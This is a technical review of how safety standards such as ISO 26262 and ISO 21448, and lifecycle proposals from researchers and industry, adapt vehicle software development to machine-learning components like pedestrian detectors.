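# Development lifecycles for safety-critical machine-learning software in automated vehicles

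## Why the V-model needs changing for learned components

A development lifecycle is the ordered set of stages a product goes through, from its first requirements to operation and retirement. Car software usually follows the V-model, which pairs each step of specification with a later test at the same level of detail. Engineers write requirements for the whole vehicle, then for its systems, then for pieces of software small enough for one programmer to write. They then test in the opposite order, starting with the smallest pieces. The model is named for the shape of its diagram, in which the specifications descend on the left and the tests climb on the right.

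A machine-learning (ML) component in an automated car, such as the detector that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from data rather than from code written line by line. People label the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. Components made this way fit the V-model badly, so since about 2017 researchers, standards bodies and car companies have proposed lifecycles with added stages for data, training and monitoring.

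### The V-model in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) makes the V-model the reference process for the whole series. Parts 3 to 7 follow the V-model. Part 3 covers the concept, Part 4 the system, Part 5 hardware, Part 6 software, and Part 7 production and operation.

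For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, engineers use the concept phase to list what could go wrong at the vehicle level. The car might fail to brake for a person, or it might brake hard on a motorway when nobody is there and be hit by the lorry behind. The engineers rate each hazard and turn it into a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "avoid missing or late braking for a pedestrian". They then derive functional safety requirements from the safety goals, as Henriksson, Borg and Englund describe in *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018). At the system level, ISO (2018) starts with a technical safety concept, in which the engineers decide how sensors, computers and brakes will together meet those requirements.

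The software has its own smaller V. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), it goes down from software safety requirements through architectural design to the design and implementation of units. On the way up, unit verification checks the units against their design, integration tests check the architecture, and tests of the embedded software check the software safety requirements. Engineers then test the system and finally the vehicle, where they check the safety goals. A stage is finished when its work products (documents, code, test reports) exist and have passed review. Anyone can then trace a line of code back to the hazard that explains why it is there.

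How strict this has to be depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least stringent, to D. Engineers determine the level from three judgements. Severity (S) is how badly people could get hurt, exposure (E) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability (C) is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm.

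The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center applied the method to a lane-centering system, which steers to keep a car in its lane, for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. The analysts considered a car with an inattentive driver hitting a rigid roadside obstacle at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway. They rated severity S3 because such a crash can kill, exposure E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation, and controllability C3 because a distracted driver can hardly take over in time. Each rating is the highest in its category, and together they give ASIL D.

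No other combination gives D. The lookup table matches a sum of the three class numbers, where 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM, ordinary quality management without special safety requirements. The analysts went through 48 driving situations and gave each hazard its worst rating. With an attentive driver, the understeering hazard was rated only B. From automation Level 3 upwards, where the car does the driving and nobody has to watch the road, all five of the system's hazards were rated D. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for a car that nobody drives, so the analysts assumed C3, the most cautious choice, for Levels 4 and 5. The requirements under a safety goal inherit its rating, although engineers can lower it by sharing a requirement among redundant, sufficiently independent elements. An ML component in a highly automated car can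 therefore easily be subject to the strictest rules in the standard.

### Harm without a fault

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works and every line of code does what its programmer intended. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because the scope of Part 6 excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers risk from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance that can cause harm without a malfunction. ISO's examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly, and ISO calls such causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

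Under ISO 21448, engineers specify the function, identify its hazards and set criteria for acceptable residual risk. They then look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun or a person half hidden behind a van, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Remedies include changing the system, restricting when it may operate and handing control to the driver. The engineers test known scenarios and separately try to estimate the risk from dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The work continues after the cars are on the road.

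The pedestrian detector's possible failures divide fairly cleanly between the two standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults that corrupt the memory holding the weights, as well as bugs in the code that resizes the image. ISO 21448, which is limited to hazards that ISO 26262 does not already cover, applies when the detector misses a person because they wore dark clothes at dusk. A mislabeled training image is harder to classify, because it is a development mistake but its only effect may be a slightly weaker detector. ISO 21448 is also of limited help in building the detector, because none of its main clauses is about data collection or training.

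### Where a pedestrian detector stops fitting

The problem starts with the specification. A software requirement should be testable, but "detect every pedestrian" can't be tested until someone defines a pedestrian. The definition has to settle whether to include a child on a sledge, a man carrying a wardrobe that hides everything but his legs, and a cyclist pushing a bicycle. Conventional components have a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will produce an output between theirs, which is hard to guarantee for some ML algorithms.

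Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), three engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, propose a partial fix in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. They would treat the test data as the requirement and specify its make-up in advance. In their made-up example, 40% of the data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own target for the share of pedestrians the model should recognise correctly, 90% by day and 85% at night. The example shows why a single overall target is not enough. If pedestrians are spread over the four conditions in the same proportions as the data, the targets average 88%. A detector that recognises 98% by day and 73% at night also averages 88%, but it misses 27% of pedestrians at night, where the target allows 15%.

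Code review has a different problem. A reviewer can read a conventional unit and notice a reversed comparison, but a modern detector typically has millions of weights, and no single one has a meaning that a reviewer could check. ISO 26262 has a category for parameter values, called calibration data, which includes the idle speed of an engine. The weights are formally similar, but an engineer can explain why a given idle speed is right. Henriksson and colleagues find it unclear how to apply the standard's rules on inspections and code reviews to deep learning, the branch of ML that uses large neural networks.

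The faults a review needs to catch can be strange. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to be using snow in the background as evidence for bears. A pedestrian detector might similarly come to depend on kerbs and zebra crossings, and a reviewer could not tell this from its weights. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest reviewing the training data, which engineers can design, and recording the training settings, including the random seeds, so that others can repeat the run.

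Branch coverage is less informative for neural networks than for hand-written code. It is the percentage of a program's branches that the tests execute, and ISO counts two branches for every if-statement. ISO 26262 highly recommends it, among other methods, for ASIL D software. In a hand-written braking routine, a branch that no test has entered often points to a situation nobody considered. A typical neural network, however, runs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Usually its only branching is a step that replaces negative values with zero, and one image is enough to send some values each way. One or two images of an empty car park can therefore bring the network's code to full branch coverage, even if none of the tests includes a pedestrian.

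Two functional-safety experts interviewed by Henriksson and colleagues thought that existing tools could handle the measurement. The paper itself concludes that full branch coverage of a neural network is irrelevant, and that what matters is how strongly the output reacts to small disturbances of the input. The same sensitivity undermines equivalence partitioning, which groups inputs that a program should treat alike and tests one from each group. A network can give different answers for two images that look identical to a person, so passing on one is weak evidence that it will pass on the other.

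The last difficulty is that retraining can invalidate earlier test results. Suppose the detector often misses people in wheelchairs, and the team adds several thousand images of them and retrains it. Training can change every weight, so the detector may now find wheelchair users but do worse on children at night, and engineers cannot tell from the change itself which of the old test results still hold. Retraining on the same data can also change the detector's behaviour if the weights start from different values. ISO handles alterations to existing systems by tailoring the safety lifecycle to the alteration, which works as long as engineers know what the alteration affects. The National Academies argue that systems on open roads will keep encountering new things, such as unfamiliar kinds of vehicle, and need a permanent loop of detecting them, collecting data and retraining.

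Much of the V-model still applies. Henriksson and colleagues report an earlier analysis by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who found 27 unit-level methods that the standard highly recommends for ASIL D and judged that only seven needed adapting to ML. But those seven include inspection and branch coverage, which supply much of the evidence that a unit is sound, so the problem is larger than the count suggests. Still, the problems are concentrated near the bottom of the V, where the model relies on a human-made design between the requirement and the code. The National Academies also conclude that the V-model needs changing, but the changes they describe keep its shape.

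### The ordinary machine-learning workflow

ML developers have a lifecycle of their own, and it grew up largely outside safety engineering. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide it into four stages:

1. Data management: developers collect examples, label them, clean them and add artificial ones where real ones are too rare, costly or dangerous to get.
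2. Model learning: they choose a type of model and a measure of error, then train the model to make that error small.
3. Model verification: they run the trained model on data it has never seen, and in some cases prove properties of it mathematically.
4. Model deployment: they build the model into the system, monitor it in operation and update it.

If training gives poor results, developers go back for more data, and if verification fails, they return to the data or the training. Traditional development also repeats steps, but machine learning normally proceeds by experiment, and developers don't know at the outset how much data they will need. They typically estimate it from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, and choose a target partly by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the car.

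The word "validation" causes trouble when ML developers and safety engineers work together, because they use it differently. ML developers validate a model repeatedly during training in order to tune it. To safety engineers, validation is an independent assessment of whether the finished system meets its users' needs. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the two meanings. Safety engineers also pair validation with verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly.

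This confusion can make a system look safer than it is. If developers try fifty versions of a detector on the same images and keep the one with the highest score, its lead is partly luck, and its score on those images is too high to serve as safety evidence. Naming the data by its use helps avoid the confusion. Developers train the model on development data and compare models on internal test data, which they usually call the validation set. Verification data is kept from them for the final check. The National Academies would go further and have a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification and validation.

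### Four phases for comparing lifecycles

The V-model and the ML workflow each cover something the other lacks. *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* (Rabe, Milz and Mäder, 2021) divides the work on a dependable ML component into four phases and uses them to sort published research. It takes its concept of the operational design domain (ODD) from SAE, the engineering society. The ODD is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving function is designed to work.

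| Phase | Work in it | Nearest stage in Ashmore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain specification | Specify the ODD; at the end, verify that the finished component behaves as specified within it | None; the requirements arrive from the system |
| Data orchestration and preparation | Gather training data, judge its quality and its coverage of the ODD and of rare cases, split off test data | Data management |
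| Model training | Choose the architecture and settings, train, verify and validate the model | Model learning and model verification |
| Model integration | Combine the model with conventional software and hardware, add safeguards for errors during operation | Model deployment |

Rabe and colleagues give training data its own phase because they compare its role to that of source code in conventional software. They tested their grouping by sorting the nine steps of the W-model, a process that the European aviation safety agency helped write in 2020, into their phases. Eight steps each fit into a single phase, while implementing the model spanned training and integration.

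The grouping into four phases is deliberately coarse. The specification phase contains both the first and the last piece of work, so the phases are better read as kinds of work than as a strict sequence. No separate phase covers monitoring the cars after sale and feeding what they encounter back into the data, although ISO 21448 and the ordinary ML workflow both provide for this. The grouping also gives little guidance on how to carry out each phase. A usable lifecycle must also specify which stages it adds to the V-model, where the data requirements come from, what decides that a stage is finished, and what the team must prove again after retraining.

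### Current editions

As of early December 2026, neither standard has a newer edition in force. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from December 2018. ISO confirmed Part 6 in a 2024 review and now lists it as due for revision. A third edition is in preparation, and a 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. The ballot dates are consistent with the safety company UL's forecast, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), that the new edition would not appear before 2027.

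ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, published in June 2022, and ISO has marked it for revision. That revision is at an early stage. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. In 2024, ISO also published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. A company that wants to take a trained detector through ISO 26262 today still has to follow software rules from 2018, and several research groups have worked out what the company would have to add to them.

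## Adding data and training phases to ISO 26262

Three of these proposals extend the software V of ISO 26262. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada checked each of the standard's software requirements to decide whether it still makes sense for a trained model. Engineers at exida, a functional-safety consultancy, found places for machine learning in the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. A group that includes two specialists from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, added three phases and recommended tests for them. All three proposals rely on the standard's assumption that a more rigorous process gives a safer product. That assumption is much harder to defend for a trained model than for hand-written code.

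### The software requirements, one at a time

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies five places where the standard would have to treat an ML component differently from other software, spread over the hazard analysis in Part 3 and the software development in Part 6. Some hazards arise without a malfunction, as when drivers stop watching the steering because they think the assistance is smarter than it is. The standard's definition of a hazard would have to widen to include these. Other hazards come from how a component learns. A car trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and penalises bad, might learn that it avoids the penalty for driving too close to other cars when its sensors fail to detect them. ISO 26262 can already handle that case, because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward.

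Salay and colleagues advise against end-to-end designs, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate units to specify or test, and its internal structure can change arbitrarily if engineers retrain it on slightly different data. They would instead confine ML to individual components connected by ordinary code.

They also sorted the 34 methods that Part 6 lists for the unit level and judged that about 40% have no meaning for an ML component. For example, a neural network has no counterpart to the rule against using one variable name for two purposes. Henriksson and colleagues took a more favorable result from the same group's work, in which only seven of 27 methods highly recommended for ASIL D needed adapting. The highly recommended methods that carry over unchanged also tend to belong to the lower ASILs, where they matter least.

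Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then reviewed every requirement in Part 6. Their paper appeared a few months before the current edition of the standard, so they worked from the first edition, published in 2011. They argue that most of the difficulty arises because nobody can completely specify something like a pedestrian, and because people cannot read a trained network the way they read code.

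To see how much each obstacle costs, they calculated how many of the standard's methods survive it. Each method *m* has a weight *R(m, a)* at each ASIL *a*, which is 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it recommends it. *C(m)* is 1 if the method still works under the obstacle and 0 if it does not. The score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all verification methods or all testing methods. The scores hardly vary with the ASIL, so Salay and Czarnecki average them over the four levels.

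| Condition | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A deep-learning pedestrian detector has both problems, a case the table does not cover. A method would help only if it worked under both conditions, so the detector's scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

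The first proposed change is a requirement, at the start of software development, to use ordinary code instead of machine learning (ML) wherever ordinary code can do the job. For example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs ML, but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and implement it with lidar, radar and signal processing. If the car only has to avoid hitting people, the obstacle requirement is enough, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. The car needs to know which obstacle is a person only in harder cases, such as when it cannot avoid hitting one of two things.

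For the components that remain, they kept some of the standard, changed some and dropped some, and added twelve requirements of their own.

| Decision | Main items |
|---|---|
| Kept | Fault tolerance in the architecture; notations for describing a design; a test environment close to the real one; tests of interfaces and resource use |
| Adapted | Software safety requirements; the check that those requirements are adequate; measures of how much of the implementation the tests exercise |
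| Dropped | Ten source-code principles, such as limits on pointers and recursion; most coding guidelines; the comparison test between model and code |
| Added | The decision on whether to use ML; requirements on datasets, model selection, features, training, data splitting and validation; an analysis of why each test passed or failed |

One of the two parts of the adapted safety requirements is the strongest partial specification that the team can write. For a pedestrian detector, being under 8 feet tall is a necessary condition, because anything taller is almost certainly not a pedestrian. Being a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is sufficient, because such a figure almost certainly is a pedestrian, but it is not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. The team can also list changes that should not affect the answer, such as moving the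 person to another part of the image or adding snow. These rules help the team catch wrong labels and generate extra training images, and the car can check the detector's output against them on the road. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that a rule about legs is useful only if something can recognise legs, which are about as hard to specify as pedestrians.

The other part is a specification of the data. The team divides the possible inputs into groups, as software testers do, and requires enough examples from each, with more from the groups where a mistake would be most dangerous. Under three of the new requirements, the team must then collect the data, check it against this specification and estimate the remaining uncertainty, including uncertainty from differences between the test images and real roads.

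The requirements on the model are stricter than ordinary ML practice. The team has to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and justify anything more opaque in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. It also has to show that every feature the model uses is causally related to the answer. The average brightness of an image would not be acceptable for finding pedestrians, however well it correlated with their presence in the data. Deep networks learn their own features, so the team checks these after training, using tools that estimate which parts of an image led to a particular output. The team also has to check the training procedure for overfitting, differences between the training environment and the road, and changes in the road environment over time, and check whether the measure of error takes safety into account. It has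 to record how it splits the data between training, validation and testing.

Testing ends when the error rate is acceptable for the ASIL, but Salay and Czarnecki don't propose a figure for any level. If the rate stays too high, the architecture has to compensate. In one of their patterns, an ordinary obstacle detector alone provides the safety function, and the ML pedestrian detector only improves the car's behaviour within the limits that the obstacle detector sets. None of the twelve new requirements deals with retraining. When a test fails, the team works through a list of questions about whether more data, another model or a change in training could fix the problem, but it has to decide for itself which earlier results still hold after the change.

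### Machine learning in the existing documents

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, describe what each of the standard's work products should contain when a function uses ML, without adding stages. They argue that a new standard would take a lot of time and negotiation to write and might contradict the existing ones. ISO 26262 also leaves plenty to interpretation. For example, it names fault injection as a test but doesn't define how to do it, which leaves room for equivalent methods suited to ML.

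They start earlier than Salay and Czarnecki do, in the concept phase, when engineers are still defining the vehicle function. This is partly because two different neural networks that check each other may need two graphics processors, and a team that waits until the software stage to bring in its ML engineers may find that the car has only one.

The worked example is a Level 3 lane-keeping system for dry highways in daylight at up to 120 km/h. The concept documents list the model misreading an unfamiliar lane marking as a hazard and set the goal of preventing lane departure. From the start, they also require a retraining process in which the car recognises unfamiliar road scenes and sends them to servers, engineers update the model with the newly labelled scenes, and the car receives the new version. At the system level, two different algorithms use separate cameras and a voter decides between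 them.

The team sets the data requirements when it derives its software safety requirements from these earlier documents. They require images of different road types and weather, with lane boundaries marked pixel by pixel. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10% of them. The dataset then goes through the same stages as the code. Its architecture covers how the team records and labels the data, and its detailed design covers the file format. Collecting and labelling images counts as implementation. Verification includes sending 20% of the data to other suppliers to check the labels.

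The example becomes more interesting when things go wrong. Radlak and colleagues invent a set of findings to show which document should catch which mistake:

- The system-level safety analysis reveals that the two algorithms have similar designs and learned from the same data, so they are likely to fail on the same images.
- The analysis of dependent failures shows that somebody produced the second set of labels by shifting the first by a constant amount.
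- The final software tests show that the dataset has no winter roads, and that the monitor in the car fails to recognise winter and lets the driver switch the system on.

The last finding shows why a dataset may need images from outside the operational design domain. The system isn't designed to work in snow, but the monitor has to recognise snow to reject those images.

Implementation ends with a frozen model, whose weights must not change during unit testing. The model then has to meet the performance targets in the team's requirements. Radlak and colleagues don't prescribe these targets and note that the 10% and 20% in their example are arbitrary. For retraining, they rely on the standard's existing change-management process. The team has to plan early for every foreseeable reason to update the model, such as an anomaly on the road or a new law that requires additional tests. Radlak and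 colleagues don't specify which evidence the team must produce again after each kind of update.

The standard's back-to-back test compares a design model with the code made from it. Salay and Czarnecki drop it as inapplicable to ML, but Radlak and colleagues keep it to compare the trained model with the version that runs in the car. Their reading is more useful because converting the model, in their example from Python to C++, could introduce errors that a test of the trained model would miss.

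Radlak and colleagues had not tried the scheme on a real product, and they call their work preliminary. To validate the scheme, a team would have to write the requirements, collect a dataset to match, train the model, and improve both after road tests. The researchers think even existing manufacturers could not cover everything involved without help from universities.

### Three new phases at CARIAD

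*A Systematic Approach to Enhancing ISO 26262* (Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke, 2024) adds three phases to the software lifecycle: "prepare data", "train ML model" and "deploy ML model". Each phase has defined inputs, methods and outputs, in the same format as the phases in ISO 26262. Iyenghar described them in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's May 2025 newsletter (SCSC, 2025).

The first phase starts from quality-checked data and metadata. The second produces a model that is often only a prototype. In the third, the team adapts the prototype to the limits of the car's hardware, combines it with the other software and tests it again. It makes sense to treat deployment as a separate phase because the model that runs in the car may differ slightly from the one that passed the earlier tests.

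For each phase, the group chose properties that the output must have. Among them are completeness, consistency, robustness, explainability and the ability to handle uncertainty. It then chose test methods for those properties in four steps:

1. It selected two sources of methods, an ISO technical report on testing AI systems and ISO/PAS 8800, which was still a draft when the paper appeared.
2. It analysed which of their methods suit which phase, and wrote a definition and a practical description of each.
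3. It gave each method a rating for rigour, R1 or R2, using an approach from IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives.
4. It drew up tables that match methods to properties, and derived recommendations for ASIL A and B from them.

According to CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), the more effective a test method is rated at achieving the desired property, the higher the ASIL the component can reach. A phase is therefore finished when sufficiently effective tests show that its output has the required properties. Iyenghar acknowledges that the choice of sources and properties rests on expert judgement. The borrowing from IEC 61508 also rests on expert judgement, in a sense, because according to Radlak and colleagues that standard explicitly recommends against using AI algorithms.

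The scheme gives much less guidance on writing requirements. Iyenghar calls specification and design crucial but focuses mainly on testing, so the phases are more useful for checking a dataset than for deciding what it should contain. They also include no separate rule for retraining. Since each phase uses the output of the one before, a change to the data would presumably mean repeating all three.

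The group limited its recommendations to ASIL A and B. Iyenghar leaves the higher levels to future work and gives no technical reason for the limit. The limit is serious because, in the lane-centering analysis for NHTSA, all five hazards were rated ASIL D from Level 3 upwards.

A possible way around this is ASIL decomposition, which shares a requirement among redundant elements, for example two at ASIL B for a requirement at ASIL D. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes it as a way to bring new components into a car safely.

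A rule in ISO 26262 restricts ASIL decomposition for perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system's redundant sensor channels had to keep their original level because the standard permits a lower one only if each channel can meet the original requirement by itself, and no channel detects every object every time. On this reading, two ASIL B detectors cannot be combined to meet an ASIL D requirement, so the CARIAD group's recommendations do not extend to D-rated functions through decomposition.

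The published evidence that the scheme works is thin. According to CARIAD, development teams at Volkswagen already use it. One engineer there reports that it helped the team find and document gaps in the data selected for a model. Another says it provides objective release criteria and reduces the need for time-consuming tests in the vehicle. CARIAD gives no figures for these benefits.

### Whether rigour can stand in for an error rate

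Salay and Czarnecki call the assumption behind the ASIL scheme the safety assurance principle. It holds that if engineers develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level. The team uses the methods listed for its ASIL and assumes the resulting failure rate is low enough, without having to measure it.

Werling and colleagues write that, for hand-written code, experience shows ISO 26262's mostly qualitative measures exclude software errors well enough for each ASIL. The measures should also work because a programming error is in a specific place in the code. Once a test exposes the error, a programmer can correct it and usually be confident that the correction hasn't disturbed unrelated functions.

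Neither the experience nor the reason carries over easily to a trained model, since retraining can change any of its answers. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) attributes the difference to machine learning being non-deterministic, so that rigorous testing gives less assurance than it does for normal software. This is only part of the explanation, because a frozen network usually gives the same answer to the same image. The bigger problem is that the network is sensitive to small changes in the image.

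The software rules also make no allowance for a component that engineers expect to be wrong some of the time. ISO 26262 expects unit tests to show that software does what its specification requires, and Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. Kuwajima and colleagues describe a hypothetical detector that has to recognise 90% of pedestrians by day. On 10,000 test pedestrians, it could meet its target and still leave 1,000 failures to assess. The hardware rules, by contrast, accept a very low failure rate because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns.

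Much of the dispute is over whether a perception error is more like a software bug or a hardware breakdown. Werling and colleagues take a position close to the hardware view. They consider the standard's practice of resolving every identified error its most significant limitation for automated driving. They argue that if a requirement calls for detecting a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, enough testing will always find a violation. They would treat such errors as random variables, estimate how often they occur, and calculate whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

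A simplified example shows how. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them see one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimated failure probability of a sensor with *k* misses in *n* encounters is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Even the sensor that never failed gets a probability above zero, because 1,000 successes don't prove perfection. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability

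p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

which is about one encounter in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, a team would need about 100,000 encounters without a single failure, or 100 times as much data.

This estimates how often the car will fail to brake, which a rating of R1 or R2 does not. But almost all of the saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. The same counts are compatible with two sensors having missed the same pedestrian once. The car would then have failed once in 1,000 encounters, and the estimate would be about 2 in 1,000, some 180 times higher. Werling and colleagues use the independent case only as a first step. They point out that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background, and they devote much of their validation to finding such shared causes of failure. Their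 method also depends on encounters that represent real traffic. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that an error rate measured in development may not match the one on the road.

Salay and Czarnecki, who proposed extensions to the standard, respond to this criticism by accepting that an ML component will have an error rate and aiming to reduce it. Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that more or better training data alone could make the rate acceptable at a high ASIL, so they insist on fault tolerance around the component. This approach keeps the ASIL scheme for the system but gives up much of it for the model.

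CARIAD's more practical reply is that car makers have to show that a safety-critical function meets its ASIL, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system can do so. Werling and colleagues agree that the standard's methods do not vary with the integrity level. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, makes the broader complaint that current standards mention the need to make ML safe but do not prescribe specific techniques for doing it rigorously across the whole process. Given this gap, a table of rated methods is useful because a development team can follow it and an independent assessor can check the team's work against it.

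That is a good reason to have some mapping from methods to levels, but it isn't evidence that this mapping is right. The ratings are expert opinions of how well a test demonstrates a property such as robustness. To connect them to safety, somebody would have to develop comparable detectors, one with the lighter set of methods and one with the stricter set, and compare how many pedestrians each misses on data that neither team has seen. Radlak and colleagues similarly objected that Salay and Czarnecki sort methods by whether they apply to ML, not by how well they catch the new kinds of failure.

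Rigour is more clearly useful against mistakes in the process itself, such as copied labels, test images that leaked into the training set, and a faulty conversion to the car's hardware. People can find and correct these mistakes, much like bugs. Werling and colleagues divide the work along these lines. They apply the standard's measures to the software that combines the sensor channels, including full line and branch coverage of the voter at ASIL B. They also develop the neural networks in each channel under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but they use recorded drives, test-track experiments and simulation to estimate how often those networks will be wrong.

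## Two lifecycles written for neural networks: Safety First and the W-model

Safety First and the W-model start from the steps developers follow to build a neural network and attach safety work to each one, whereas the proposals to extend ISO 26262 start from the standard and look for places where a trained model could fit. Eleven car makers, suppliers and technology companies published Safety First in 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, published the W-model in 2020. Both lifecycles are for supervised learning, in which developers supply the right answer for every training example.

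### Four steps in the industry white paper

Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, describe how to design and test cars at automation Levels 3 and 4. They worked for Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. Their appendix on deep neural networks has four steps, which they offer as guidance, not a complete solution. Like Salay and colleagues, they leave out end-to-end networks. Their example is a detector that takes camera images and lidar data and returns a box around each object, with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

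| Step | What the team does | Main work products |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Sets the ODD, the object classes, the performance measures and the hardware limits | Specifications for the dataset, the labels, the network and the performance measures |
| Specify | Collects and labels the data, designs the network and the software around it | Labelled dataset, already split; reports on label quality and dataset coverage; architecture specification |
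| Develop and Evaluate | Trains, tests and compresses the network | Training settings, including random seeds; a record of the training run; test reports; the chosen compression method |
| Deploy and Monitor | Watches the network's inputs and behaviour on the road | Reports on performance, rare cases and changes in the input data |

The data requirements come from the Define step, where the team turns the requirements on the car into requirements on the network and its data. It must establish, for example, how many types of object the detector must recognise, at what rate, and whether it must find them on the hard shoulder as well as in the car's own lane. The team must also establish how much data is available. That is realistic, but asking at this point could lead a team to set targets that its existing data can meet.

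Wood and colleagues note that networks perform poorly when two classes are hard to tell apart, such as "child" and "grown-up person". A class as broad as "dynamic object", however, gives the software that plans the car's path too little information to react safely. The development team also has to decide in writing how to label borderline cases, such as whether someone on a Segway is a person or a cyclist, because a network can only perform safely if its training labels are consistent.

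Safety First recommends a dataset spread evenly over classes and conditions, with pedestrians of different sizes, poses and clothing in different light and weather, and with more real images than artificial ones. An even spread gives the network enough examples of rare conditions, but it makes the overall test score a poor estimate of the error rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians on fine days, 10% on fine nights, 10% on rainy days and 35% on rainy nights. It misses 15% overall if the test set has equal numbers of pedestrians from each condition, but 10.5% with the 40/30/20/10 mix that Kuwajima and colleagues used in their example. A team that follows the white paper therefore has to report each condition separately or weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

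In the Specify step, the team also designs observers, software that runs beside the network and checks it. One observer might reject a pedestrian box that is four metres tall, and another might compare the incoming image with the statistics of the training data. Wood and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Some comes from the world, as when fog hides a person, and more training would not remove it. The rest comes from the model, and the team can use it to decide which images to collect next.

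The loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, usually doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is, so Wood and colleagues suggest adding terms for safety requirements. When the network fails on internal test images, they also expect the team to add similar images to the development data. If the team trains on the failed images themselves, it has to replace them in the test data so that the network isn't tested on images it has already learned from.

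Each step ends with its listed work products, and the performance measures from the Define step provide the targets. The appendix gives no thresholds for these measures and does not vary them with the ASIL. An assessor could check that a coverage report exists, but would have to rely on the company's judgement of whether the coverage is good enough.

### Monitoring after release

The fourth step is the main thing that the white paper adds to the schemes built on ISO 26262, few of which say much about the time after sale. Wood and colleagues give four reasons for monitoring a network on the road:

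- A network gives an output for any input, including an object that it has never seen.
- It tends to be as confident in unclear situations as in clear ones, because its training labels were all presented as certain.
- It may base its decisions on features that mean nothing to a person.
- Its performance can change when road scenes differ only slightly from the training data.

Suppose a city allows a new kind of delivery robot on its pavements. The cars' observers detect that some images no longer resemble the training data, and the company collects those images. The team can then add a safety mechanism, take the affected streets out of the ODD, or revise the dataset specification and retrain. If it retrains, it faces the difficult choice of how strongly to over-represent a rare object. Any of these changes goes through a formal change-control process to decide whether to release a new version,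 validate the system again, or both.

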